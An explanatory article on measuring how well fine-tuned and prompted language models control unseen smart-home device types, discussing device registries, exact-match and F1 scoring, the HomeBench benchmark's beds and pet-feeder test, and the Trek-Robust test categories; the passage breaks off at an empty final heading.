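# How well language models control device types they were not trained on, and how this is measured

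## From a request to a device command, and what counts as an unseen device

A smart home is a set of household devices, such as lights, heaters and door locks, that software can control over a network. Voice assistants have offered this control for years, but *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that they still have trouble with ambiguous or complex instructions. Large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, handle loose phrasing better, so researchers have begun to use them to turn everyday requests into device commands.

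However, homeowners buy new types of devices, so a model trained on commands for lights and heaters may have to run a pet feeder. Whether it can do so depends on what information it receives with the request and how much the pet feeder differs from the devices it was trained on.

### Function calling and the device registry

In function calling, a language model outputs a structured command, with a function name and arguments, that other software can execute. Google's developer guide *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes four steps. First, the developer describes each available function, including its name, purpose and parameters. The application then sends these descriptions to the model with the user's request. Next, the model returns a function name with arguments, and the application, not the model, runs the function. Finally, the application passes the result back so that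 the model can write a reply. In Google's example, the function sets a light's brightness, from 0 to 100, and its colour temperature, which can be daylight, cool or warm. Given the request "Turn the lights down to a romantic level", which mentions neither value, the model returns a brightness of 25 and the setting "warm".

A home has many functions of this kind, and no two homes have the same ones. The model therefore needs a device registry: a list of the home's rooms, devices, functions and allowed values, which it receives at run time. The registry usually comes with the current state of each device. Here is a very small one, in roughly the layout that HomeBench uses:

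```
bedroom.light      state: on   brightness: 80 (range 0-100)
   turn_on()  turn_off()  set_brightness(int)  set_color(red, green, blue)
bedroom.heating    state: on   temperature: 19 (range 16-30)
   turn_on()  turn_off()  set_temperature(int)
kitchen.light      state: on   brightness: 60 (range 0-100)
   turn_on()  turn_off()  set_brightness(int)
```

For the request "dim the bedroom light to 50", the correct output is `bedroom.light.set_brightness(50)`, because the registry contains a bedroom with a light, the light has a brightness function, and 50 is within the range. If the user instead says "dim the bedroom light by 20", the model also needs the current brightness. If that is 80, the correct value is 60. Researchers use the term "grounding" for choosing the device, function and value that exist in a particular home.

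Some requests have no correct command, such as a request to turn on the bedroom fan in a home without one, or to set a light to 150 when no light in the home can go that high. The correct output for these requests is a refusal, written as `error_input` in HomeBench.

Real registries are much longer. Every simulated home in HomeBench has at least 47 devices, whose states and functions together take up more than 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) counts about 140 possible actions per home. Grounding then mostly means finding the right line among many similar ones.

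### The four parts of a command

*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) splits each command into an operation, a device, an argument and a value, and a model can get any of them wrong. In the bedroom example, the operation is "set", the device is `bedroom.light`, the argument is "brightness" and the value is 50.

| Part | Faulty command | Result |
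|---|---|---|
| Operation | `bedroom.light.turn_on()` | The light stays at 80 |
| Device | `kitchen.light.set_brightness(50)` | The wrong light dims |
| Argument | `bedroom.light.set_color(50)` | The number goes to the colour function, which needs three |
| Value | `bedroom.light.set_brightness(15)` | The bedroom is too dark |

The parts are not fully independent. Since `turn_on()` takes no argument, a model that picks it by mistake also omits the argument and its value. Software will not always catch an error. HomeBench's aromatherapy devices have an intensity from 0 to 100 and an interval from 10 to 60, so 50 is valid for both, and a command that confuses the two will run without an error message.

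Masood and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, to control a home with only four devices. When asked to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that did not exist, the largest model produced a command for it anyway, while the two smaller ones changed the living-room thermostat. The models should have refused a request to set the balcony light to 150%, but the smallest passed on the value 150 and the largest reduced it to 100. For "good night, secure the front door", the largest model unlocked the door before locking it, and the others wrote commands that the lock could not execute.

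Zhang and colleagues group the operation and the argument together because both come from a small vocabulary that recurs from home to home, whereas the device and the value depend on the home. The device and the value are also the parts that models lose first under pruning, the removal of components to make a model smaller. For a new type of device, the word for the operation may also be new, and the model then has to find it in the registry too.

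### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Developers commonly prepare a model for this work by either prompting or fine-tuning it. A prompted model is a pretrained model that receives instructions, the device registry, and perhaps a few sample requests with their answers, but has no further training on device commands. To fine-tune a model, developers train it on many requests paired with the correct commands, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match. A fine-tuned model normally also receives the registry with each request.

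*A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting and fine-tuning across networked devices in general. Prompting needs little computation, development time or labelled data, but tends to produce more errors on specialised tasks. Fine-tuning lowers the error rate but needs more of these resources, and the resulting model covers a narrower range of tasks. The difference in accuracy can be large. Masood and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on requests from familiar homes. It handled 49.5% of them fully correctly with prompting alone, and 89.7% after fine-tuning on about 22,000 requests.

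When a fine-tuned model receives a request for a pet feeder, its task depends on whether the registry lists the feeder's functions. If it does not, the model may know in general what a pet feeder does, but it cannot find out whether this one needs `feed()`, `dispense()` or `release_food()`, and only one of these will work. If the registry does contain a line such as `living_room.pet_feeder.dispense(portions:int)`, the model has to connect "give the cat her dinner" with that line, copy the name and fill in a number, as it has done many times with lights and heaters.

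This is why transfer to new devices is possible, and the idea began outside smart homes. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on examples that drew on 16,464 functions of online services, such as weather and sports data. They reported that the model could use functions outside its training data when given only the documentation for them. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from language models, likewise links success with new tools to understanding documentation rather than remembering earlier calls.

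Listing a device in the registry does not guarantee that the model will control it correctly, because fine-tuning rewards correct commands however the model produces them. One model may learn to find the matching line in the registry and copy it, while another may learn to associate "the light in the kitchen" directly with `kitchen.light` because that pairing was right in thousands of training examples. Both give the same answers on familiar homes. Their answers can differ when the registry contains something that was not in the training data, so tests with unseen devices help show which method a model has learned.

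### Kinds of novelty

A device can be new to a model in several ways, which differ in how much of the correct output the model could have learned in training. The table lists them from least to most novel. Most of its examples follow those that Masood and colleagues used to build their tests.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Make the kitchen pretty dim, around 20" in place of "Set the brightness of the light in the kitchen to 20" |
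| Home layout | Familiar devices in a nursery or an attic |
| Device of a known type | A second light, with the name `hue_lamp_3` |
| Function on a known type | A light with a timer |
| Device type | A pet feeder or a lawn-mowing robot |
| Command format | `light.turn_on(entity_id=guest_bedroom.light,brightness_pct=40)` in place of `guest_bedroom.light.set_brightness(40)` |

When only the wording of a request is new, the model has already been trained to produce the whole output. A new layout or a new light changes the names but not the functions. A timer adds a function name and perhaps a new kind of value. A new device type can add both a new device name and new functions. A new command format can change the entire output string, even for a light the model was trained to control.

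Qin and colleagues used a similar but shorter scale for online services, going from new instructions for known tools, to new tools in a known category, to new tools in a new category. The last step is closest to an unseen device type, meaning a category of device absent from the fine-tuning data.

The order in the table is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a new device type can consist largely of old functions. Google explains in its documentation for device makers that a device type gets its functionality from "traits", reusable sets of functions, and that makers may add whichever traits they want. Google's *Smart Home Bed Guide* says that controlling a bed may involve adjusting modes and setting scenes. Nine of the 15 device types in HomeBench's training data have a `turn_on` function, and seven have `set_mode`. A bed with those two functions would be an unseen type, but "bed" would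 be the only unfamiliar word in the command.

A pet feeder is a harder case. Google's *Smart Home Dispense Trait Schema* describes a function that dispenses a stated amount of one or more items, or a preset such as a "cat food bowl". No device on HomeBench's training list does anything similar. Two test sets can therefore both include "unseen device types" but require very different amounts of transfer, so it helps to check which functions the new devices have before comparing scores.

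### Unseen in which data?

Anyone with the fine-tuning data can check whether a device type occurs in it by searching for the type's name and likely synonyms. A paper's list of training types may not be enough to settle this. HomeBench's list has no pet feeder, but the sample code that Li and colleagues print for constructing a virtual living room has a line that adds one, either to the room or to a list of absent devices. The code may come from a later version, written for the test with new devices, so only the training examples can show whether the model was trained on pet feeders.

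A supposedly unseen device may still have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Wei and colleagues note that language models acquire general knowledge from large-scale web data, and the companies that build the models rarely publish that text. The web has plenty of material on such devices. Google's *Smart Home Pet Feeder Guide* is a public page that describes the type and its use for dispensing food or water. Android Police's *Google Assistant can now adjust your bed, open your closet* described voice control of beds in December 2019, more than five years before HomeBench used beds as a new device. A given model may not have trained on these pages, but nobody outside the company that built it can rule out that it did. Even if the training text were public, a search for exact device names would miss a page about "automatic cat food dispensers".

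In practice, "unseen" can only mean absent from the fine-tuning data. A model can still learn from pretraining that a pet feeder is relevant to a hungry cat, which affects how results should be read. The effect is smaller than one might expect, because the model has to get the feeder's name in a particular home, and the number of portions the device accepts, from the registry. The label "unseen" is of little use for a prompted model, which has no fine-tuning data on device commands, so every device type is equally unseen.

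### Scoring a command

Exact match is the strictest of the common scores. It counts a request as correct only if the output contains all the correct commands and no others. The order of the commands does not matter in the versions that Masood and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use. The score for a test set is the share of requests that pass. HomeBench calls this measure the success rate.

Three other scores give partial credit:

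- Precision is the number of correct commands divided by the number of commands in the output.
- Recall is the number of correct commands divided by the number that the request required.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The request "dim the bedroom light to 50, set the bedroom heating to 22 and turn off the kitchen light" requires three commands. Suppose a model gets the first two right but turns off the bedroom light, with `bedroom.light.turn_off()`, instead of the kitchen light. Two of its three commands are correct, so precision is 2/3. It produced two of the three required commands, so recall is also 2/3. F1 is 2 × 2/3 × 2/3 ÷ 4/3 = 2/3, or about 0.67, and exact match is 0.

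Precision and recall agree here only because the output happens to have the right length. Other outputs for the same request separate them:

| Output | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, one wrong | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two correct, nothing else | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Three correct, one extra | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Three correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

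None of these scores measures the consequences of an error. In the first row, the model earns two thirds of the credit even though it leaves the user in a dark bedroom with the kitchen light still on.

A model's score on long requests can depend heavily on whether it is graded by request or by command. HomeBench includes requests that mix possible and impossible commands, with an average of about six commands each. With four sample answers in its prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini got most of the individual commands in these requests right, with an F1 score of 85.57%, but it handled only 38.49% of the requests without any mistake.

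Exact match also assumes that each request has a single agreed answer. Many different sequences of calls to online services can satisfy the same request, so Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether each request had succeeded. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 87.1% of the time. Device commands are short and uniform enough to compare directly, but exact match counts even small differences as errors. A model that turns a light on and then sets it to 40 will fail if the answer key contains only the second command, even though the light ends up as the user wanted. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, lost a point on HomeBench for writing `set_mode("fan_only")` instead of `set_mode(fan_only)`. Li and colleagues found similar format errors in about a third of GPT-4o's failures.

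Refusals count as outputs, so HomeBench expects `error_input` three times for a request containing three impossible commands. A model that refused everything would get full marks on impossible requests and none on possible ones. Refusing requests that could have been carried out is called over-refusal, and it goes unnoticed unless a test set contains enough possible requests and reports their scores separately. With unseen devices, a model may over-refuse because it treats a device missing from its training data as though it were missing from the home.

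## HomeBench: adding beds and pet feeders

HomeBench is a public collection of smart-home requests, each paired with the correct commands. Li and colleagues, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Beihang University and the technology company Baidu, presented it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. They fine-tuned a model on requests for 15 device types, then tested it on two more, beds and pet feeders. They report that the model did about as well on the two new types as on the 15 it was trained on.

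If that is right, a model can learn to control household devices in general from a fairly short list of them. However, the scores for the new devices appear only as curves in a plot, and pet feeders may have been in the training data. The meaning of the result also depends on how the group made its homes and requests.

### Homes, commands and requests

Li and colleagues began with the devices rather than collecting requests from real households. They wrote a small program for each of 15 types: lights, air conditioners, heaters, fans, air purifiers, humidifiers, dehumidifiers, water heaters, aromatherapy devices, media players, robot vacuums, curtains, blinds, garage doors and bins. They kept only the essential functions of some devices and gave others extra functions at random, so one home's light may have a colour function that another's lacks, though both are named `light`.

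HomeBench then designs twelve rooms, from a master bedroom to a garage, and places randomly chosen devices in them under a few rules. For instance, a living room gets either an air conditioner or both a heater and a fan, and either a humidifier or a dehumidifier. Repeating the process produced 100 homes.

HomeBench generated its requests from the answers. It listed the possible commands in a home and gave them to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with two examples and an instruction to write what a person would say. A command could carry a note that the user wanted a relative change. In one of the examples, the command `set_intensity(30)` has the note "increase 2 percent", and the request reads "Increase the intensity of the humidifier by 2% in the guest bedroom." Since 30 is right only if the humidifier is at 28, a model that receives this request has to look up the current state.

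The researchers also started from commands to make impossible requests. They picked a device the room lacked, or a function a device lacked, had GPT-3.5 write the request, and recorded `error_input` as the answer. To make longer requests, they drew commands at random from the possible and impossible ones and had GPT-3.5 combine them into one sentence.

This method is cheap and supplies an answer for every request. In the group's comparison, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 requests in about two minutes for less than 50 cents, while human writers took almost four hours and cost about $25 for the same number. The group judged the quality to be comparable. It also checked a tenth of the requests for each home and rejected homes whose sample scored poorly.

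HomeBench still contained some wrong answers. Masood and colleagues, who later reworked HomeBench for their own tests, dropped 1,310 of 15,476 test requests, or about 8%, because the recorded answer did not fit the home. Some of these answers used a function that did not exist or a value outside the allowed range. The original test gives no credit to a model that handles such a request correctly.

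### Five classes of request

HomeBench has 173,647 requests. Li and colleagues used 138,917 for training, 17,364 for validation (checking a model during development) and 17,366 for testing. The requests fall into five classes, depending on how many devices they involve and whether the home can carry them out. The table gives a shortened example of each.

| Class | Example | Correct output | Test requests |
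|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | Balcony light to 50 | `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)` | 6,187 |
| Invalid, one device | Pause the living-room media player | `error_input` | 6,765 |
| Valid, several devices | Guest-bedroom air conditioner to 20 degrees, foyer light to 50, study dehumidifier up by 32% | Three commands | 245 |
| Invalid, several devices | Study humidifier to 60, balcony media player to volume 60, balcony curtain to 20 | `error_input` three times | 97 |
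| Mixed, several devices | Guest-bedroom air conditioner to 16 degrees, study light off, balcony media player down by 30%, master-bedroom dehumidifier to 60, bathroom heating to 27 degrees | Two commands, `error_input` twice, one command | 4,072 |

Two of the classes are very small because of the random draw. If half of the commands are impossible, a request with two commands has a 1 in 2 chance of being all valid or all invalid. With six commands, the chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. Most long requests are therefore in the mixed class, which averages 6.2 commands in the test set, compared with 3.0 for the all-valid class and 2.3 for the all-invalid class. A lower score on mixed requests may simply reflect their length. In the smallest class, one request changes the score by about one percentage point.

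Single-device requests make up three quarters of the test set, and 40% of all test requests call only for refusals. A program that answered every command with one refusal would get an overall exact-match score of 39.5%. Li and colleagues prompted 13 models with instructions and the registry but no sample answers, and ten scored below 39.5%. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest, but any overall HomeBench score is still worth comparing with the score of such a program.

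Later researchers have used different parts of the test set. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), on adapting models and the software around them, uses 342 test requests, the total of the all-valid and all-invalid multi-device classes. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, used 4,414 requests that they describe as mixed, but that is the total of all three multi-device classes, and only 92% of those requests are mixed. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

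### Fine-tuning on familiar devices

The model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original parameters as they are and trains a much smaller set alongside them. Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the fine-tuned model uses

W + (α/r) × B × A

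B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. Training changes only A and B. The group chose r = 16 and α = 32, so the product of B and A is doubled. If W had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would contain 16 million numbers, while A and B together would contain 128,000.

The group trained the model for two epochs (full passes through the training requests) and tested it after every 100 steps (updates of A and B). Scores rose in every class and levelled off after the first epoch.

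The group published no table of the final scores, but their description gives bounds for them. They report that the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4o in every class of request, even when GPT-4o had four sample answers in its prompt. The model's exact-match score was above 80% in every class except valid multi-device and mixed multi-device requests, where it was below 70%. The last column of this table shows the bounds that follow from these statements. All figures are exact-match scores in per cent.

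| Class | Qwen2.5-7B, four sample answers | GPT-4o, four sample answers | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 66.96 | 74.25 | Above 80 |
| Invalid, one device | 14.07 | 87.10 | Above 87.10 |
| Valid, several devices | 37.55 | 45.71 | Between 45.71 and 70 |
| Invalid, several devices | 0.00 | 61.86 | Above 80 |
| Mixed, several devices | 0.49 | 23.35 | Between 23.35 and 70 |

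The model improved most on impossible requests. This is some evidence that it uses the registry, because a request to pause the living-room media player is possible in one home and impossible in another. The evidence is not conclusive because HomeBench's training and test requests share the same homes and sentence templates, as Masood and colleagues point out. The training data contain about 490 valid single-device requests per home for roughly 140 possible actions, so each action occurs three or four times on average. The training data therefore usually include requests similar to a given test request, for the same device in the same home, perhaps with a different number.

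Newer models make so few errors on familiar devices that there is little left to measure. After Masood and colleagues removed the faulty answers, their fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B scored 99.8% on requests in HomeBench's original wording. That model is smaller and more recent than the one in the original experiment.

Most of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's remaining errors came from overlooking or misreading something in the registry, or from refusing a request that the home could carry out. Li and colleagues illustrate both with GPT-4o. When asked to lower a media player's volume by 3 from 28, it chose 20 instead of 25. It also refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. Such refusals accounted for 805 of GPT-4o's 1,593 failures on valid single-device requests. Both kinds of error could become more common with an unseen device type, because the model would depend more heavily on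 the registry.

### The test with beds and pet feeders

Li and colleagues created two device types, beds and pet feeders, for the out-of-distribution test and tracked the model's scores on them during training. They write that its performance "remained consistent with its test set results" and attribute this to the robustness and diversity of their dataset.

They show these scores as curves and the make-up of the new test set as a chart, but give no values for either in the text or a table. They do not state whether scores on single-device requests fell with the new devices, or how much scores on multi-device requests changed. They also do not define "consistent", which could describe a fall from 90% to 85%, and that would mean 50% more errors.

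The most useful figure would be the exact-match score on valid single-device requests. To pass one, the model has to produce a correct command for a bed or a pet feeder, with no familiar device in the request to raise the score. Impossible requests are weaker evidence, because a model that refused every request about an unfamiliar device would pass them. Multi-device requests are also hard to interpret, because one that combines a pet feeder with five lights and heaters mostly tests familiar devices, and the group does not report how many of the commands in them involved the new types.

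The list of functions for beds and pet feeders is also missing, so it is hard to judge how new these device types were. It is unclear whether the devices were placed in the 100 familiar homes or in new ones. In new homes, a lower score could come from the unfamiliar layout as well as from the new device types.

Even so, HomeBench's training data give good reason to expect some transfer, because they discourage memorisation. Devices of the same type have different functions in different homes, and slightly more than half of the single-device training requests are impossible, so a model that assumes a device or function exists will often be wrong.

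### Were pet feeders absent from the training data?

Li and colleagues describe beds and pet feeders as new devices they created for this test. Their sample code for a living room gives reason to doubt that the pet feeder was new, because it includes one alongside eleven types from the published list of 15. The code places the pet feeder in the room or on the list of absent devices with equal probability.

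If this code produced the training homes, about half of the living rooms had a pet feeder. The model could then have trained on correct commands for pet feeders, and the test would not be out-of-distribution for them. In the other living rooms, the pet feeder would have been on the list of absent devices. That list probably supplied the impossible requests, so the model would also have seen pet feeder requests that it should refuse. If the group added the line only for the new test, pet feeders were as new to the model as the group reports.

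In their instructions to GPT-5 for designing new homes, Masood and colleagues list HomeBench's 15 device types and give the pet feeder as an example of a type that HomeBench lacks. This carries some weight because they had worked extensively with the data. However, they may have copied the list from the original paper, and they do not report searching the training requests for pet feeders, so it remains unresolved whether those requests include any.

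In the text, Li and colleagues draw only a joint conclusion about beds and pet feeders. Separate scores would reduce the problem, because the sample code contains no bed. The absence of a bed is weak reassurance, though, since the code builds a living room, where few people would expect one.

### Two device types and one style of request

Even if both types were new, two is a small sample for drawing conclusions about unseen devices in general. Adding more requests about pet feeders does not help much, because they all involve the same device name and the same few functions. If a model's scores on individual device types have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over two randomly chosen types has a standard error of 15/√2, or about 11 points, however many requests each type has. With 15 types, the standard error would be about 4 points.

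HomeBench's data would allow a broader test. Researchers could remove one of the 15 device types from the training data, fine-tune the model on the rest, test it on the missing type, and repeat this for the others. This would take 15 training runs, but it would also show which types are difficult. Dehumidifiers should be easy, because humidifiers have the same four functions. The bin should be harder, because no other device has its only function, `pack`.

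The wording of the requests also limits the test. Li and colleagues describe no separate method for writing requests about the new devices, so GPT-3.5 presumably wrote them in the same style as the rest, which nearly always names the room, the device, the setting and the value. If a bed had a height function, a request might be "Set the height of the bed in the guest bedroom to 40", the same form as the training requests about lights. The model can copy the command almost word for word from such a request and check the spelling against the registry. A request like "The cat is hungry" names neither a device nor a function, so the model would have to work out that a pet feeder would help.

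Masood and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite HomeBench's requests to measure how much wording matters on familiar devices. In one style, requests were more colloquial but still named the device, the room and the value. In another, the user stated only a goal, such as "It is too bright in the kitchen." The fine-tuned model was trained on all of these styles. Scores are exact-match percentages.

| Wording | Qwen3.5-4B, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned |
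|---|---|---|
| Original HomeBench request | 78.8 | 99.8 |
| Colloquial, with all details | 42.4 | 91.3 |
| Goal only | 19.6 | 77.1 |

The fine-tuned model scored almost 23 points lower on goal-only requests than on the original wording, although its training had covered both the devices and the styles. A model that scores well on beds and pet feeders in HomeBench's usual wording may therefore still fail when a user says only that the cat is hungry.

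## Trek-Robust: nine changes to the home or the request

HomeBench uses beds and pet feeders to test new device types, but a new home can also differ in its room names, light functions and command format. In November 2026, Masood and colleagues published two test sets that cover more of these differences. Trek-Base keeps HomeBench's homes and rewords its requests, while Trek-Robust makes nine kinds of change to the home or the request. One of these changes moves the request to a new home with device types that HomeBench lacks.

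The group compared its own system, Trail, in which a model only chooses among options from the registry, with a fine-tuned model that writes commands. The fine-tuned model's score fell by 20 percentage points from Trek-Base to Trek-Robust, and Trail's fell by 1. Most of this difference came from refusals, arithmetic and command formats. In homes with new device types, the two scored almost the same, and both did much worse than in familiar homes.

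### Trek-Base: familiar homes

Trek-Base has 14,166 test requests. GPT-5 reworded more than three quarters of the training and test requests. In the most common style, the user names the room and the desired effect but not the device. Before the group removed requests with faulty answers, over 40% of the test requests were for a single thing that the home could not do, so a model that always refused would still score more than a third.

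Trek-Base is an in-distribution test because it keeps HomeBench's overlap between training and test homes. It is the baseline for Trek-Robust, whose requests all began as Trek-Base requests.

### The nine categories

The table shows each change applied to a home with a bedroom light at brightness 80. Unless the table gives another request, the user says "dim the bedroom light to 50", and the original answer is `bedroom.light.set_brightness(50)`.

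| Category | Change | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The light's range shrinks from 0–100 to 0–40 | `error_input` |
| Unseen capability | A combined ceiling fan and light replaces the separate devices | `bedroom.ceiling_fan_light.set_brightness(50)` |
| Missing information | The registry omits the brightness function or marks it as unknown | `error_input` |
| Novel identity | The light's name becomes `hue_lamp_3`, with "light" as an alias | `bedroom.hue_lamp_3.set_brightness(50)` |
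| New home | "Dim the nursery ceiling light to 50", in a home from outside HomeBench | `nursery.ceiling_light.set_brightness(50)` |
| New vocabulary | The registry lists commands in another format | `hue.bedroom.light.setLevel(pct=50)` |
| Rendering | The registry is in JSON or YAML, or its rooms are in a different order | Unchanged |
| Registry scale | The home grows to about 300, 600 or 1,000 functions | Unchanged |
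| State dependence | "Brighten the bedroom light by 30" | `error_input`, because 110 is out of range; at brightness 60, the answer would be 90 |

Each category has about 200 requests, except for the counterfactual one, which has about 400. GPT-5 followed detailed rules to make the changes and work out the correct answers for the first six categories in the table. A program did both for the other three.

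For the new-home category, GPT-5 designed 20 homes with 6 to 10 rooms and 20 to 30 devices each. Every home had to include at least two room names and three device types that HomeBench lacks. The suggested types included ovens, sprinklers, door locks, pet feeders and lawn-mowing robots. GPT-5 then adapted existing requests to these homes, changing only the words for the room and the device.

GPT-5 was also instructed to prefer familiar function names, such as `turn_on`, `set_mode` and `start`, for the new device types. Many of these devices therefore probably have familiar functions, as a bed might, rather than unfamiliar ones such as a pet feeder's `dispense`.

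### How a counterfactual pair works

A counterfactual pair is one request and two homes that differ in a single respect. In the example above, the correct output is a brightness command when the light's range is 0–100 and a refusal when it is 0–40. Other pairs remove the device, add a missing one, or add a second light so that "the light" becomes ambiguous.

The pairs directly test whether a model uses the registry, because a model that ignores it will produce the same output for both homes and can get only one right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) earlier introduced similar sets of slightly altered examples for ten language datasets.

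If each request is scored separately, a model that never uses the registry can still get half of them right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) describes a stricter measure, which counts a pair only if both answers are correct. Masood and colleagues' overall scores match an average that counts each request separately, so their counterfactual scores are probably per request.

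### A model that writes commands and a model that chooses

The model that writes full commands as text is Qwen3.5-4B, in prompted and fine-tuned versions. It receives the whole registry with each request.

Trail uses a decision model, which is a language model that scores a list of options instead of writing an answer. Masood and colleagues started with JevK5, a version of Qwen3.5-4B that a developer had already fine-tuned for such choices. They trained it further on 100,000 choices from HomeBench, split equally among rooms, devices, functions and values.

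Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, describe a simple way to get probabilities from such a model. The prompt labels the options A, B, C and so on, and the model computes a score z for each letter as the next piece of text. The probability of option k is then

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all the options. Scores of 5, 1 and 1, for example, give probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02.

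Trail uses the registry to turn each request into three choices: a room, a device in that room, and a function of that device. This keeps the lists short. A home with 10 rooms, 5 devices in each and 4 functions per device has 200 possible combinations, but the three lists have only 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 entries. Each list also includes "none" for when nothing fits.

Consider again the home with a bedroom light, a bedroom heater and a kitchen light. For "dim the bedroom light to 50", the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

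| Choice | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Room | **bedroom 0.96**, kitchen 0.02, none 0.02 |
| Device | **light 0.97**, heating 0.01, none 0.02 |
| Function | **set_brightness 0.93**, set_color 0.03, turn_off 0.02, turn_on 0.01, none 0.01 |

Trail multiplies the probabilities of its three choices, 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.93, to get 0.87. It refuses if the product is below 0.27, a threshold that the group set using validation requests. Since 0.87 is above the threshold, ordinary code then reads the 50 from the request and checks it against the allowed range. The result is `bedroom.light.set_brightness(50)`.

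Suppose the user asks for the bedroom fan, which does not exist. The model might give "none" a probability of 0.90 at the device step, the heater 0.08 and the light 0.02. Trail still follows the most probable real device, the heater, but keeps its low probability. If `turn_on` then gets 0.95, the product is 0.96 × 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.07, so Trail refuses.

This rule makes Trail fairly likely to act. If the room and the function are certain, Trail will operate a device whose probability is 0.30 even when "none" has 0.70. Ambiguous requests are also a risk. If a room has two lamps and each has a probability of 0.5, the product can be as high as 0.5, so Trail picks one unless the model puts most of the probability on "none".

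A model may give two equally good options different probabilities. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three other decision models lists of five identical correct options. The average gap between the highest and lowest probability ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points across models and datasets. Munot did not test JevK5, but the result suggests that a high probability for one lamp is weak evidence that the user meant that lamp. Trail did correctly refuse "turn off the light" in a small example home with one light in the living room and one on the balcony.

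JevK5 is good at choosing from a list. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it before Masood and colleagues trained it further. It always found the right entry among up to 64 options, but was right only 53% of the time when it had to combine two or more changes to one user's record. Trail's three choices are mostly the easier task of choosing from a list. When the user asks for "2 degrees cooler", code subtracts 2 from the current temperature, so the model does not have to calculate.

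### Where the fine-tuned model lost its points

The fine-tuned model's exact-match score fell from 89.7% on Trek-Base to 69.8% on Trek-Robust. Trail's fell from 86.2% to 85.3%, and the prompted model's from 49.5% to 45.1%. Scores by category, in per cent:

| Category | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New home | 55.5 | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| Unseen capability | 37.5 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| Novel identity | 57.0 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
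| New vocabulary | 30.5 | 60.0 | 91.5 |
| Missing information | 12.5 | 24.5 | 88.5 |
| Counterfactual | 55.1 | 79.9 | 85.1 |
| State dependence | 47.5 | 47.0 | 99.5 |
| Rendering | 45.0 | 91.0 | 85.5 |
| Registry scale | 55.0 | 95.0 | 90.5 |

Trail leads by 15.5 points overall on Trek-Robust. Missing information and state dependence account for almost 12 of those points, and new vocabulary for another 3. New homes, unseen capabilities and novel identities together contribute less than 1. Trek-Robust is therefore good evidence that Trail handles refusals, limits and formats better, but it provides little evidence about which system is better with new devices.

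Both versions of Qwen3.5-4B scored close to 50% on the state-dependence requests. They may have done the sum correctly every time but never checked the device's limit, which would produce a score of 50% if half of the requests stay within the device's range and half exceed it. Trail's code checks the limit every time.

The missing-information category contains only requests that a system should refuse, so it favours systems that refuse readily. Domux, a small smart-home model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, scored 69.0% in this category, far above the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, although its overall score was only 46.7%. Some of the expected refusals also depend on a convention. The answer key requires a refusal when a light's brightness function is labelled "unknown", even though the light may well be dimmable. The prompt for Qwen3.5-4B, however, calls for refusals only when a device or attribute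 does not exist.

The new-vocabulary test shows how strongly fine-tuning can tie a model to one output format. The fine-tuned model got only 60.0% of these requests right, even though the registry lists each command in its new format. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) addresses the same problem for software tools in general, where a tool keeps its purpose but its interface changes after a model is in use. The new-vocabulary test may exaggerate the weakness, because the prompt for both versions of Qwen3.5-4B includes four sample answers in HomeBench's format, and rooms unrelated to the request also keep that format. Trail does not have this problem because it selects a line from the registry instead of writing the command.

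On the counterfactual pairs, 79.9% of the fine-tuned model's individual answers were correct, as were 85.1% of Trail's. Johnson and Marasović show that if a share a of individual answers is correct, and a is more than half, the share of pairs with both answers correct is between 2a − 1 and a. That range is 60–80% for the fine-tuned model and 70–85% for Trail, so even at the low end, the fine-tuned model used the registry correctly in most pairs.

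The average understates the drop on changed homes, because one request in each pair keeps its original, familiar home. If the fine-tuned model scored 89.7% on those requests, as it did on Trek-Base, it must have scored about 70% on the changed homes. The same calculation gives about 84% for Trail. This difference supports Masood and colleagues' conclusion that the fine-tuned model relies more on associations between requests and commands that it learned in training.

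By contrast, the fine-tuned model got 91.5% of the novel-identity requests right, slightly more than on Trek-Base, although many of the answers contain names it never saw in training. It can therefore find an unfamiliar name in the registry and copy it, at least when an alias connects the name to the user's words.

### Scores with new devices

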